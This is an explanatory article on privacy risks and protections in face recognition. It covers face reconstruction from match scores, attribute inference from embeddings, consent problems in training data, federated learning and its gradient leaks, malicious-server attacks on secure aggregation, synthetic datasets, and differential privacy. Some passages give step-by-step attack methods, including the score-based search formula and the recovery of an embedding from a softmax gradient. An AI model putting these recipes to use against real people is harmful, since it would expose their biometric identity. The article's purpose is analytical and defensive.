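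The method searches only among pictures that resemble faces, because changing pixels at random would mostly produce noise. It describes each picture as an average face plus a weighted sum of 1,024 eigenfaces, which are the main patterns of variation among the FFHQ portraits. The attacker then has to find the 1,024 weights.

The search starts from the average face. At each step, the software picks a small random change *u* to the weights *c* and submits two pictures, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. If adding it gives a score of 0.12 and subtracting it gives 0.08, adding it has made the picture more like Anna. The software then updates the weights:

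$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\, k\, \frac{S(c+u) - S(c-u)}{2\sigma}\, u$$

Here *S* is the score returned by the service, *k* is the number of eigenfaces, σ sets the size of the random changes and η controls how far each step goes. The software makes ten attempts of 500 steps each and continues the best one for another 15,000. Rebuilding one face therefore takes 20,000 steps, or 40,000 submitted pictures.

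Razzhigaev and colleagues tested their rebuilt faces on pairs of LFW photographs, replacing one photograph in each same-person pair with a reconstruction. ArcFace, the recogniser under attack, classified 99.78% of all pairs correctly, compared with 99.83% for real photographs. The accuracy of FaceNet, which was not used in the search, fell from 99.18% to 92.23%. These are not success rates for the attack, because the different-person pairs were left unchanged and even a useless reconstruction would score about 50%.

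The search partly exploits ArcFace's quirks. After about 20,000 to 25,000 steps, ArcFace's score kept rising, but FaceNet's levelled off and sometimes fell.

This attack is easier to prevent than one using a stolen embedding. A login service that returns only yes or no and locks the account after a few failed attempts would not give the attacker 40,000 scores. A business customer with direct access to a comparison service might get that many. Exact scores are riskier if the attacker can submit embeddings instead of pictures, because the attacker can then solve simple equations to recover the stored embedding from a few hundred scores.

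### What a rebuilt face shows

A rebuilt face is a new picture that a recogniser matches to Anna. It isn't the selfie she sent, and it can't show where she was or what she was doing. Arc2Face can generate many portraits from one embedding, with different poses and expressions, so the pose and expression in any one portrait are not evidence about the original.

Some features do come from the embedding. In *SlerpFace*, Zhong, Mi and colleagues (2024) ran a diffusion model several times on the embedding of a real person and got the same elderly woman with glasses each time. When they used random numbers instead, the pictures varied in sex and age. But the generator can get such features wrong. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that some rebuilt faces looked older or younger than the person, and a few showed a different ethnicity, even though the recogniser accepted them. An investigator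 or stalker who trusted such a picture could go looking for the wrong person.

Shen and colleagues tried to make the rebuilt faces more convincing to people. They trained separate generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another network to combine these into a portrait. On LFW, at a false accept rate of one in 1,000, 95.1% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings matched a different photograph of the same person, compared with 58.05% for Mai and colleagues' attack on FaceNet. On AgeDB, only about 33% matched. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues reported a much higher rate on AgeDB, but their test was easier, since one older method scored 49% in it and 24% in Shen and colleagues' test.

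In a survey, 85% of participants thought Shen and colleagues' pictures resembled the originals more than pictures from three earlier methods did. This shows an improvement, but it doesn't show that Anna's friends would recognise her from the rebuilt picture.

### Reading age, sex and ethnicity directly

A thief can learn a person's sex or approximate age from an embedding without rebuilding the face. In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues used labelled photographs to train a small neural network to predict 113 attributes directly from embeddings. It predicted 39 of them with more than 90% accuracy, and another 35 passed that threshold when the researchers counted only the most confident half of its predictions.

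The table gives some of the results over all answers. The accuracy figures give equal weight to people with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50%. CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

| Attribute | Photographs | FaceNet embeddings | ArcFace embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | CelebA | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Male | LFW | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Young | CelebA | 85.5% | 83.6% |
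| Senior | LFW | 99.6% | 83.9% |
| Asian | LFW | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | LFW | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| White | LFW | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Indian | LFW | 85.2% | 50.2% |

ArcFace embeddings seem to reveal much less about ethnicity than FaceNet embeddings, but this may be due to the small amount of training data in LFW. LFW is less than a tenth the size of CelebA, and ArcFace's result for sex was also much worse on LFW than on CelebA. CelebA has no ethnicity labels, so the experiment can't show how much a larger training set would help. As Terhörst and colleagues point out, a classifier's failure to find an attribute doesn't prove that the embedding lacks it.

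The LFW results may also be too high. The researchers discarded about half of the labels as unreliable, which probably removed many of the people who were hardest to classify.

Embeddings also contain details that a recogniser is supposed to ignore. The classifier used ArcFace embeddings of CelebA photographs to detect hats with 92.8% accuracy, glasses with 90.6% and blond hair with 90.1%. A thief could therefore learn details of the selfie Anna sent, such as whether she was wearing glasses.

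## Training without pooling real photographs

Before Anna's bank can recognise her, somebody has to train the recogniser, usually on millions of photographs of other people stored in one place. Thieves and curious employees can copy those photographs too, and most of the people in them don't know the collection exists. Developers can avoid building such a collection in two main ways. Federated learning trains a shared network across many phones or organisations that keep their own pictures, and synthetic training replaces photographs of real people with images of invented ones. Some developers also train on disguised images.

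### Photographs from the web

Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M, once one of the largest public face collections, from about ten million pictures from the web. IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia and SenseTime used it to train recognisers, according to *FedFace* (Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain, 2021). Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019, after critics pointed out that the people in it had not consented.

Copies of MS-Celeb-1M stayed in use. MS1MV2, the main training set for ArcFace, and MS1MV3 are both cleaned-up versions of it. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether researchers could stop using real faces in tests. At least seven of the 24 recognisers it tested had been trained on MS1MV2 or MS1MV3.

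*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) notes that the creators of VGGFace2, another large dataset, have also withdrawn it. CASIA-WebFace, which researchers also collected from the internet, remains popular because, at 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, it is small enough for experiments.

### Photographs from customers

A company with a popular photo app can take training photographs from its users instead of searching the web for them. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising pictures, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped them by the faces they showed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that over the next two years the company extracted millions of faces from users' photographs and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets. One of these produced the recogniser behind the grouping feature. Everalbum also used that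 recogniser to develop face recognition services, which it sold to other businesses without giving them the photographs.

The FTC also accused Everalbum of misleading its users. The company had said it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also promised to delete users' pictures when they deactivated their accounts, but allegedly kept them all.

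The settlement, which the FTC finalised in 2021, required Everalbum to delete those pictures, the embeddings of users who had not given express consent, and any recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The last requirement burdens a developer most. It is hard to remove one person's influence from millions of trained weights, and a company that deletes only the pictures keeps most of what it gained from them.

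Meta faces similar accusations. In September 2026, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a proposed class action against it in a federal court in Illinois. According to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026), they accuse Meta of extracting faceprints, or embeddings, from users' photographs to develop NameTag, an unreleased face recognition system for its smart glasses. WIRED had revealed inactive code for NameTag in the Meta AI app in June. The code would compare faces seen through the glasses with faceprints on the wearer's phone, though AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* adds that Meta could send updates to the phone's database. Meta calls the suit meritless and says it has not shipped NameTag and has been open about using public posts to improve its AI.

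In what appears to be the same case, Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the claims. Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photographs, and that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the Illinois biometric privacy act, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Almost anyone who suspects that a model was trained on their face would struggle to answer the first argument, because only the developer has the list of training photographs. Statistical tests called membership inference can sometimes give outsiders evidence that a photograph was used.

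### One round of federated learning

Federated learning sends the network to the photographs. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the usual procedure, federated averaging. A server sends the current network to every phone taking part. Each phone trains the network briefly on its own pictures and sends the changed weights back. The server then averages the weights, giving more influence to phones with more pictures:

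$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i n_i\, \theta_i$$

Here θ_i stands for the weights from phone *i*, *n_i* is the number of photographs on that phone, and *n* is the total. The server sends out the averaged network and the next round begins.

For example, one weight starts at 0.50, and three phones have 10, 20 and 30 photographs. After local training, the phones return 0.53, 0.47 and 0.52 for that weight. The new value is the average weighted by number of photographs, (10 × 0.53 + 20 × 0.47 + 30 × 0.52) / 60 = 0.505. A real network repeats this calculation for millions of weights in each round, and Aggarwal and colleagues ran 200 rounds.

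### A phone with only one face

Google uses federated learning to improve word predictions on its phone keyboard, where every user types many different words. Face recognition is harder to train this way because a phone may hold pictures of only its owner. The model must learn to produce similar outputs for pictures of the same person and different outputs for pictures of different people, and a phone with pictures of only one person has no examples for the second task.

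If each phone only trains the network to pull the embeddings of one person's photos together, the network can meet that goal on every phone by giving every face the same embedding. Aggarwal and colleagues found that something close to this happens. They trained a network on 9,000 people from CASIA-WebFace in the ordinary way, then continued training across 1,000 simulated phones, each holding photos of one additional person. Plain federated averaging reduced the network's accuracy on LFW from 99.15% to 68.88%, where guessing would score 50%.

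Training builds up a table of vectors, one per person. Sending this table to every phone would let Anna's phone push her vector away from everyone else's, but it would also be much like publishing the participants' templates.

### Keeping people apart

FedFace gives the pushing to the server. Each phone starts its owner's vector at the average of their embeddings, trains on the owner's pictures, and sends back both the network and the vector. The server averages the networks and then moves any two vectors apart if they are too close. If *d* is the distance between the vectors *w* of two people and *v* is the smallest distance the server wants, it reduces

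$$\sum_{c} \sum_{c' \neq c} \big(\max\{0,\; v - d(w_c, w_{c'})\}\big)^2$$

Pairs already further apart than *v* add nothing to the sum. Each phone gets back only its owner's vector. This step raised FedFace's accuracy on LFW from 75.90% to 99.28%, compared with 99.32% when the researchers pooled the additional people's photographs. On IJB-C, FedFace achieved about 86% of the improvement that pooling brought.

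These results show that federated learning can improve a good recogniser, but not that it can build one from scratch, because the experiment began by pooling the pictures of nine tenths of the people in it. FedFace protects participants from one another but not from the server, which receives something very close to Anna's average embedding.

Niu and Deng (2021), in *Federated Learning for Face Recognition with Gradient Correction*, trained a network from scratch. They divided CASIA-WebFace among 36 clients, each with many people, to simulate 36 companies training together. A client can push its own people's vectors apart but has no information about the other clients' people, so two similar-looking people at different clients may end up with almost the same vector. In their method, FedGC, the server pushes such pairs apart after each round, and pushes hardest on the most similar ones. Niu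 and Deng call the vectors private, but in their algorithm every client sends its vectors to the server, so they are private only from the other clients.

The table compares both methods with central training. The FedGC results use CosFace, a margin loss similar to ArcFace. The last column shows federated averaging without the server's extra step.

| Method and test | Central training | Federated method | Averaging alone |
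|---|---|---|---|
| FedFace, accuracy on LFW | 99.32% | 99.28% | 68.88% |
| FedFace, true pairs on IJB-C at one false accept in 1,000 | 88.76% | 88.21% | 14.04% |
| FedGC, accuracy on LFW | 99.10% | 98.83% | 98.17% |
| FedGC, true pairs on IJB-C at one false accept in 1,000 | 79.45% | 83.40% | 77.12% |
| FedGC, true pairs on MegaFace at one false accept in a million | 83.30% | 72.82% | 62.62% |

On the MegaFace test, which involves finding the right person among a million other pictures, FedGC missed about 27% of true pairs, compared with 17% for central training. This contradicts Niu and Deng's conclusion that FedGC can match central training. The results that favour FedGC may be partly due to a weak comparison. Niu and Deng used a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, whereas developers usually lower it during training. Their centrally trained ArcFace network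 scored only 97.62% on LFW, lower than a network trained with the same loss using averaging alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedFR*, object to sending a person's vector to the server at all. In their method, each phone downloads a public collection of face photographs, along with the vectors of the people in it, and trains the network to keep its owner's vector away from theirs. To save time, it uses only the public pictures most similar to the owner's, according to the current network. The phone sends back the network and the updated public vectors, but keeps the owner's vector. It also trains a small add-on, tuned to its registered users, that never leaves the device. Liu and colleagues report that FedFR beat earlier federated methods. But it requires copying a large collection of real people's photographs to every participating phone. Some of their tests used MS-Celeb-1M, which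 Microsoft had withdrawn two years earlier.

PrivacyFace, the method in *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters* (2022), shares information about groups instead of individuals. Each client finds a group of people with similar vectors, averages the vectors, adds random noise with a differential privacy guarantee, and sends the result to the server. The server passes these noisy averages to the other clients, which train their networks to keep their own people's vectors away from the averages. This suits a company with thousands of customers better than a phone, because on Anna's phone the group's average would be her own vector and only the noise would protect her.

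Clients can also avoid sharing vectors altogether. *IPFed* (2024) describes methods in which each client assigns every person a fixed random vector and never sends it to the server. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, typically within about 2.5 degrees, so different people's vectors are well separated without any coordination between clients. However, a random vector is unrelated to a person's appearance, which makes the network's task harder. In Niu and Deng's tests, keeping the vectors fixed lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 86.30% to 79.18% with CosFace, although it helped slightly with a plain softmax loss.

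| Method | How it separates people | What the server receives about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| FedFace | The server pushes all the vectors apart | Her vector and her phone's network |
| FedGC | Each client separates its own people, and the server separates clients | Her vector and her client's network |
| FedFR | Her phone compares her with public faces | Her phone's network and its changes to public people's vectors |
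| PrivacyFace | Clients compare their people with noisy group averages | Her client's network, and a noisy average if she is in the group |
| Fixed random vectors | Random directions are already far apart | Her client's network |

### Why an update can contain the embedding

Keeping Anna's vector secret doesn't help if the server can work out her embedding from the changes that training makes. With a plain softmax output layer, the server can do this with almost no work.

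Let *x* be the embedding of Anna's photograph and *w_j* the vector for person *j*. The layer gives each person a score *z_j* = *w_j* · *x* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If *y* is Anna's position in the table, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

To adjust Anna's vector, the phone needs to know how the loss changes with it. Raising her score *z_y* changes the first term at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of *p_y*. The score itself changes with *w_y* at a rate of *x*, because it is just the product of the two. Multiplying these rates gives

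$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_y} = (p_y - 1)\, x$$

This is the gradient for the true class, which is Anna's embedding multiplied by a single negative number. Niu and Deng give the same formula but use it to improve accuracy rather than to attack anyone.

Suppose Anna's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the network gives her a probability of 0.6. The gradient is −0.4 × (2, 1, 2) = (−0.8, −0.4, −0.8). A curious server can flip the signs to get (0.8, 0.4, 0.8), whose cosine similarity to her embedding is 1. The server doesn't need the probability, because it affects only the vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. The server can then use the flipped vector as a template or feed it to a generator that rebuilds her face.

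Training on several photographs doesn't hide her. Suppose the phone also has her other selfie, with embedding (2, 2, 1), and the model gives a probability of 0.5 that it is her. The two gradients then add up to −(1.8, 1.4, 1.3). Flipping the signs gives a vector with a similarity of 0.97 to the first embedding and 0.98 to the second. This vector is a weighted average of her embeddings, which would probably make a better template than either picture alone.

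Margin losses such as ArcFace scale every vector to the same length, and their gradient contains only the part of the embedding at right angles to Anna's vector. The missing part lies along her vector, so for a server that has this vector, only one angle is unknown, and the server can try its possible values one by one.

FedFR may have a similar leak. When a plain softmax layer trains on Anna's photograph, the gradient for each other person's vector is *p_j* × *x*, so her photograph shifts those vectors along her embedding too. FedFR's phones send back the vectors of public people, which may carry traces of her face, mixed with the effects of the many public pictures used in the same training.

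Even if the phone keeps the whole table, it still returns the changes to the rest of the network. In a gradient inversion attack, the server starts with a random picture *x*′, computes the update it would cause, and changes the picture step by step until that update resembles the real one, *g*:

$$\min_{x'} \big\| \nabla_\theta L(x') - g \big\|^2$$

Gradient inversion, which reconstructs training pictures from the model update a phone sends, is easiest when the phone has trained on one picture. It gets harder as the phone uses more pictures or takes more training steps before sending the update. A 2026 survey by Yuan, Wu and colleagues, *Privacy-preserving Computation in Trustworthy Face Recognition*, still lists gradient inversion as a weakness of federated learning.

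### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the phones' updates to compute the average. Secure aggregation gives it the total without revealing the individual updates. Every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total.

Suppose the updates for one weight are 3 from Anna, 5 from Ben and 4 from Carla. Anna and Ben agree on 20, which she adds and he subtracts. Anna and Carla agree on 7, which Anna subtracts and Carla adds. Ben and Carla agree on 9, which he adds and she subtracts. The phones send these numbers:

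| Phone | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 + 20 − 7 | 16 |
| Ben | 5 − 20 + 9 | −6 |
| Carla | 4 + 7 − 9 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 |

The masks cancel, so 12 is also the sum of 3, 5 and 4. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and let the arithmetic wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that each number sent looks completely random.

Phones often lose their connection, which would leave uncancelled masks in the total. Each phone therefore uses secret sharing to split the seed of its masks among the others, so that if it drops out, enough of them can rebuild the masks. A dishonest server might pretend that Anna's phone had dropped out after receiving her update, and ask the others for her masks. The standard protocol prevents this by adding a second mask to each update and having the other phones help remove either one, but never both.

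Secure aggregation works for the shared network but not for methods that send one vector per person. FedFace's server needs each vector separately to push them apart. Adding up whole tables of vectors would not hide them either. Only Anna's phone changes Anna's row, so the total for that row would be her vector plus zeros.

An honest-but-curious server learns only the total over many phones. A malicious server has several ways around this:

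- It can fill a round with fake phones. If it controls Ben and Carla, it knows that they sent 5 and 4, and it subtracts these from 12 to get Anna's 3.
- It can send the other phones a broken network that produces updates of zero, so that the total is Anna's update alone.
- It can add a layer that copies the input into the update. If a unit in this layer computes *w* · *x* + *b*, its gradient for *w* equals its gradient for *b* multiplied by *x*. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, and if the layer comes first in the network, *x* is the photograph. By making different units respond to pictures of different brightness, the server can separate several photographs in one total.

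Phones can defend themselves by comparing a hash of the network before they train, refusing unfamiliar designs, and requiring proof that the other participants are real. They can also add noise to their updates, which limits what the total reveals but reduces accuracy. None of this helps much if the provider also writes the app, because the provider could release a version that uploads the pictures. It would risk being caught, because outsiders examine apps. For example, WIRED's report on NameTag was based on code that Meta had not switched on.

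### Faces of people who don't exist

Synthetic training avoids these problems if the pictures really do show nobody. Developers make them in two ways.

DigiFace-1M is a collection of about 1.2 million pictures of 110,000 invented people, made with the methods of computer games. Software combines a 3D head with hair, glasses and other accessories, lights it, and renders it from several angles. The only real faces used to make it were 3D scans of a small number of people who had consented. Rendered skin and hair don't look quite like photographs, so networks trained on the collection do worse on real faces.

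Most newer collections of synthetic faces come from image generators that learned from real photographs. The generator has to produce many pictures of each invented person that vary as much as real snapshots but still show the same person. If the pictures are too alike, the recogniser doesn't learn to handle bad light or a turned head, but if they vary too much, different people start to look like one another.

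DCFace, a diffusion model trained on CASIA-WebFace, takes one input for the person and another for the style, such as pose and lighting. IDiff-Face, a diffusion model trained on FFHQ portraits, turns an embedding into a face. To create a new identity, its developers give it a random embedding or the embedding of a synthetic face from another generator, and they vary the noise to get different pictures. Vec2Face also starts from embedding-like vectors and changes them slightly to vary the picture. IDiff-Face and Vec2Face therefore work much like the generators that rebuild faces from stolen embeddings, except that their input should not come from a real person.

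### How close synthetic training comes

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) compares collections by the average accuracy that recognisers trained on them reach on five benchmarks of real faces: LFW, CFP-FP, AgeDB-30, CALFW and CPLFW.

| Training set | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VariFace | Synthetic, unreleased | 95.67% |
| VIGFace | Synthetic, unreleased | 94.91% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 94.70% |
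| Vec2Face | Synthetic, public | 93.52% |
| CemiFace | Synthetic, public | 93.22% |

Models trained on the best public synthetic set are 1.2 percentage points less accurate than those trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs, and the best unreleased synthetic set beats it by a point. These results are impressive, but CASIA-WebFace is a weak comparison because it has less than a tenth as many photographs as MS1MV2. Vec2Face also needed 300,000 invented people to come within 1.2 points of CASIA-WebFace, which has only 10,575 real ones. A company that can lawfully use millions of real photographs would still lose accuracy by switching to synthetic ones.

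Researchers also need faces for testing. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked whether 12 synthetic collections rank recognisers in the same order as seven real benchmarks. Vec2Face and MorphFace, a 2025 collection, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order. Agreement fell to 0.77 and 0.79 when the researchers set the threshold strictly enough to allow no false accepts. A bank that cares most about keeping false accepts rare should therefore still test on real faces. ControlFace10k, which its developers designed for testing, ranked the recognisers in roughly reverse order, with a correlation of −0.52.

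### Real people in synthetic collections

A generator can memorise its training pictures and reproduce them as supposedly new people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel looked for this in six synthetic collections: DCFace, two versions of IDiff-Face, GANDiffFace, IDNet and SFace. They compared the embedding of every synthetic picture with that of every real picture in the generator's training set, which meant about 250 billion comparisons for the half-million-picture version of DCFace. They then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each collection by eye.

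They found real people in all six. Some synthetic pictures were near copies of a training photograph, and others showed the same person in a different pose or light. In DCFace, clear cases appeared among the top 100 pairs, even though its developers had removed pictures too similar to the training data.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel published only examples on which several observers all agreed. They discarded many high-scoring pairs because the pictures showed young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart, contained no face, or didn't look like the same person. They did not estimate what share of each collection leaks.

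They also report that almost every synthetic picture had a match in the training set at a threshold of one false accept in 10,000. Chance could explain this. At that threshold, searching CASIA-WebFace's 494,414 photographs for an unrelated face should return about 49 false matches. Even counting each of the 10,575 people only once, it should return about one. The pairs that people recognised by eye are much stronger evidence of leakage.

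*Beyond Real Faces*, which Borsukiewicz also led, is more reassuring. For every collection tested, the most common similarity between a synthetic face and its nearest real one was below 0.4, which the paper treats as proper separation. The two findings are compatible because the most common score describes a typical picture, whereas Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel searched for the worst ones. A collection of half a million faces could contain hundreds of near-copies without changing that score. Both studies suggest that most synthetic faces are new and a small number are near-copies of real ones.

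Anyone who wants to trace a recogniser back to real people first has to know which photo collections it was trained on. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues showed in *Have I Seen You?* (July 2026) how to find this out from embeddings alone. A recogniser places the embeddings of people in its training set further apart than those of other people. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 500 people from each candidate collection, then measured how similar the embeddings of 500 others from the same collection were to that average. An unusually low similarity suggests that the recogniser was trained on that collection.

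Researchers tested 11 recognisers, each trained on a different synthetic set, and identified the right set every time. They then used the same test to find which of seven real collections the generator had learned from, and were right for six of the 11, compared with about two expected from random guessing.

An attacker with the real collection could then search it for close matches to the synthetic faces, as Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did. Such an attacker already has the photographs, so the search reveals only that certain people's pictures helped to train the generator. The synthetic collection poses a greater risk to the people whose faces it nearly copies. Its developers may share it freely because it supposedly shows nobody, and anyone who downloads it can match those faces to real people.

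## Adding noise with a privacy guarantee

Federated learning keeps Anna's photographs on her phone, and training on synthetic faces may make them unnecessary. But neither method limits what someone can learn about her from a finished model or from the numbers her phone sends. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding random noise. It works well for statistics about large groups, but face recognition is harder because the service has to identify one particular person.

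### The inequality

Chamikara, Bertok and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let *x* and *y* be two databases that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(y) \in S]$$

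Suppose *x* contains Anna's data and *y* doesn't. Any output is then at most e^ε times as likely with her data as without it, and vice versa. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on her data. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

The factor also limits how much an observer can learn. An observer who starts out 50% sure that Anna is in the database can become at most 73% sure at epsilon 1, but 99.97% sure at epsilon 8. Chamikara and colleagues accept any epsilon up to 9, which is a loose limit.

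The noise needed depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the released number. The Laplace mechanism draws noise *z* from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\, e^{-\varepsilon |z| / \Delta}$$

The average size of this noise is Δ/ε, so halving epsilon doubles it.

### One number at epsilon 1 and epsilon 8

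Suppose a phone sends the provider one measurement of its owner's face, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Since a face could have any value on the scale, the sensitivity is 1.

The provider receives 0.9 and wants to know whose phone sent it. The noise was 0.1 if Anna's phone sent it and 0.7 if Ben's did. According to the Laplace formula, noise of 0.1 is e^(0.6ε) times as likely as noise of 0.7.

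| | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the noise | 1 | 0.125 |
| Chance that the noise is smaller than 0.25 | 22% | 86% |
| How much likelier 0.9 is from Anna than from Ben | 1.8 times | 122 times |
| Provider's confidence that it is Anna, starting from 50% | 65% | 99.2% |

At epsilon 1, the provider can barely tell Anna from Ben, and a recogniser that has only this number does no better. Both can tell them apart at epsilon 8.

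### Who adds the noise

In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the real data and adds noise to what it releases. In the local form, each user adds noise to their own data before sending it.

The local form needs far more noise. Suppose a company wants the average of 10,000 people's measurements, each between 0 and 1, at epsilon 1. One person can change the average by at most 0.0001, so a trusted company only has to add noise of about that size. If each person adds noise to their own measurement instead, much of it cancels out in the average, but the remaining error is about 100 times larger.

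Anna can't use the central form to hide her selfie from the provider, because the provider would receive the real picture first. The central form can still protect her from the provider's customers, or from people who obtain a model trained on her pictures.

### PEEP: noise on eigenfaces

PEEP, a method by Chamikara and colleagues, uses the local form of differential privacy. It represents each face by its eigenface weights, the same representation used in the attack that rebuilds faces from similarity scores.

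1. A computer on the user's side shrinks the photograph to 47 by 62 pixels and works out how much of each eigenface it contains. In several tests PEEP used 128 eigenfaces, which gives 128 weights.
2. It rescales each weight to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε to each weight.
4. The provider stores only the noisy weights, and trains a small neural network to match them to names.
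5. When someone submits a new photograph, the user's side processes it in the same way and the network names the person.

Nothing the provider later computes from the noisy weights can weaken the guarantee, a property called post-processing. Adding the noise and recognising a face together take about 0.006 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

The main test used the five people with at least 100 photographs each in LFW. Of the 1,140 photographs, 530 showed George W. Bush, so always answering "Bush" would be right 46% of the time. Chamikara and colleagues trained on 70% of the photographs and varied epsilon from 0.5 to 8. Accuracy was 85% without noise and 79% at epsilon 8. They put PEEP's accuracy at around 70% to 90% under standard privacy settings, but found that accuracy was reasonable only above epsilon 4.

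Eigenface recognition dates from 1991 and is far less accurate than current methods. Even without noise, PEEP's network made mistakes choosing among five people. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025), ArcFace embeddings identified the right person out of 80 in 99.42% of cases. PEEP's network also recognises only people it trained on, and it did better with more photographs of each person. A bank would have to retrain it for every new customer, often with a single selfie.

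PEEP's guarantee is also much weaker than its epsilon suggests. For a list of numbers, the Laplace mechanism scales its noise to the largest possible total change, called the sensitivity, which is 128 for 128 weights between 0 and 1. Chamikara and colleagues considered a larger sensitivity but used 1, because more noise would have made the data much less useful. Their epsilon therefore covers only one weight. The privacy budgets of the weights add up, so an epsilon of 8 per weight becomes 1,024 for the whole face. To bring the total down to 8, PEEP would have to add noise with an average size of 16 to each weight.

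Chamikara and colleagues also tried to rebuild faces from the noisy weights. At epsilon 4 and above, some features appeared, but not enough for them to identify the person. This is weak evidence of protection, because they judged the pictures by eye and did not train a generator to remove the noise.

### Noise on pixels

Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, apply local noise to the picture itself and train an ArcFace recogniser on the results. Their software first removes the broad shapes that people rely on to recognise a face. It then writes each colour pixel as 24 bits and flips some of them at random. A bit with budget ε_b keeps its value with probability

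$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon_b}}{e^{\varepsilon_b} + 1}$$

A bit with a budget of 1 therefore flips 27% of the time. The software gives larger budgets to the bits that affect the picture most, such as the leading bits of the brightness. Cao and colleagues report these accuracies on LFW, where guessing scores 50%:

| Epsilon per pixel | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|
| No noise | 99.77% |
| 20 | 99.75% |
| 12 | 99.30% |
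| 5.2 | 89.31% |
| 2.4 | 53.62% |
| 1 | 52.88% |

Recognition is almost perfect at an epsilon of 20 per pixel, but a face crop has 12,544 pixels, so the total epsilon for the picture is about 250,000. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for a whole image is loose, but argue that independent noise on every pixel still breaks up the contours that identify a face. Their accuracy figures weaken this argument, because the recogniser could still tell people apart by combining many noisy pixels.

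They also trained a classifier to link a noisy picture to an ordinary photograph of the same person. On LFW, the classifier beat guessing by only 4.5 percentage points. However, the noise procedure is public, so a provider could apply it to the ordinary photograph and use the recogniser that scored 99.75% to compare the two noisy pictures.

### Noise on embeddings and scores

Kaushik and colleagues added Laplace noise directly to embeddings, hoping to hide sex, age and ethnicity while preserving identity. The noise hid sex, reducing a classifier's accuracy on ArcFace embeddings from 98.12% to 49.49%. But it also reduced correct identification among 80 people from 99.42% to 1.28%, about the same as guessing.

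Kaushik and colleagues recommend an epsilon of 0.1 or less, which by their formula means noise with an average size of at least 20. That is hundreds of times larger than the numbers in a 512-number embedding of length 1, which are typically about 0.04. Even this much noise does not achieve the stated guarantee, because they set the sensitivity to 2, the greatest straight-line distance between two embeddings. The Laplace mechanism instead needs the greatest possible sum of the absolute changes to all 512 numbers, which is about 45, so a stated epsilon of 0.1 is really about 2.3.

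Razeghi and Rahimi (2026), in *ScoreShield*, use the central form to protect stored embeddings from whoever receives the match scores. The provider compares a probe with its gallery and adds noise to each score before returning it. They use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and requires a slightly looser guarantee with a second number, δ, added to the right-hand side of the inequality. A score can range from −1 to 1, so the sensitivity is 2, and their basic formula for the standard deviation is

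$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With δ at 0.0001, this gives 8.9 at epsilon 1, several times the whole range of scores. Razeghi and Rahimi therefore show face recognition results at much larger values:

| Epsilon | Accuracy on LFW | True pairs on IJB-C at one false accept in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.70% | 93.72% |
| 100 | 92.05% | 86.85% |
| 70 | 86.72% | 75.10% |
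| 35 | 71.52% | 17.60% |
| 20 | 61.67% | 0% |

Strict thresholds suffer most, because even a small chance of large noise produces too many false accepts.

An epsilon value is hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. The table compares the noise added in these four methods. Readers also need to check what epsilon covers in methods that learn a separate noise budget for each image frequency.

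| Method | Stated epsilon | What it covers | Epsilon for one face, sent or compared once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 8 | One of 128 weights | 1,024 |
| LDP-Slicing | 20 | One of 12,544 pixels | About 250,000 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | 0.1 | An embedding, with too small a sensitivity | About 2.3 |
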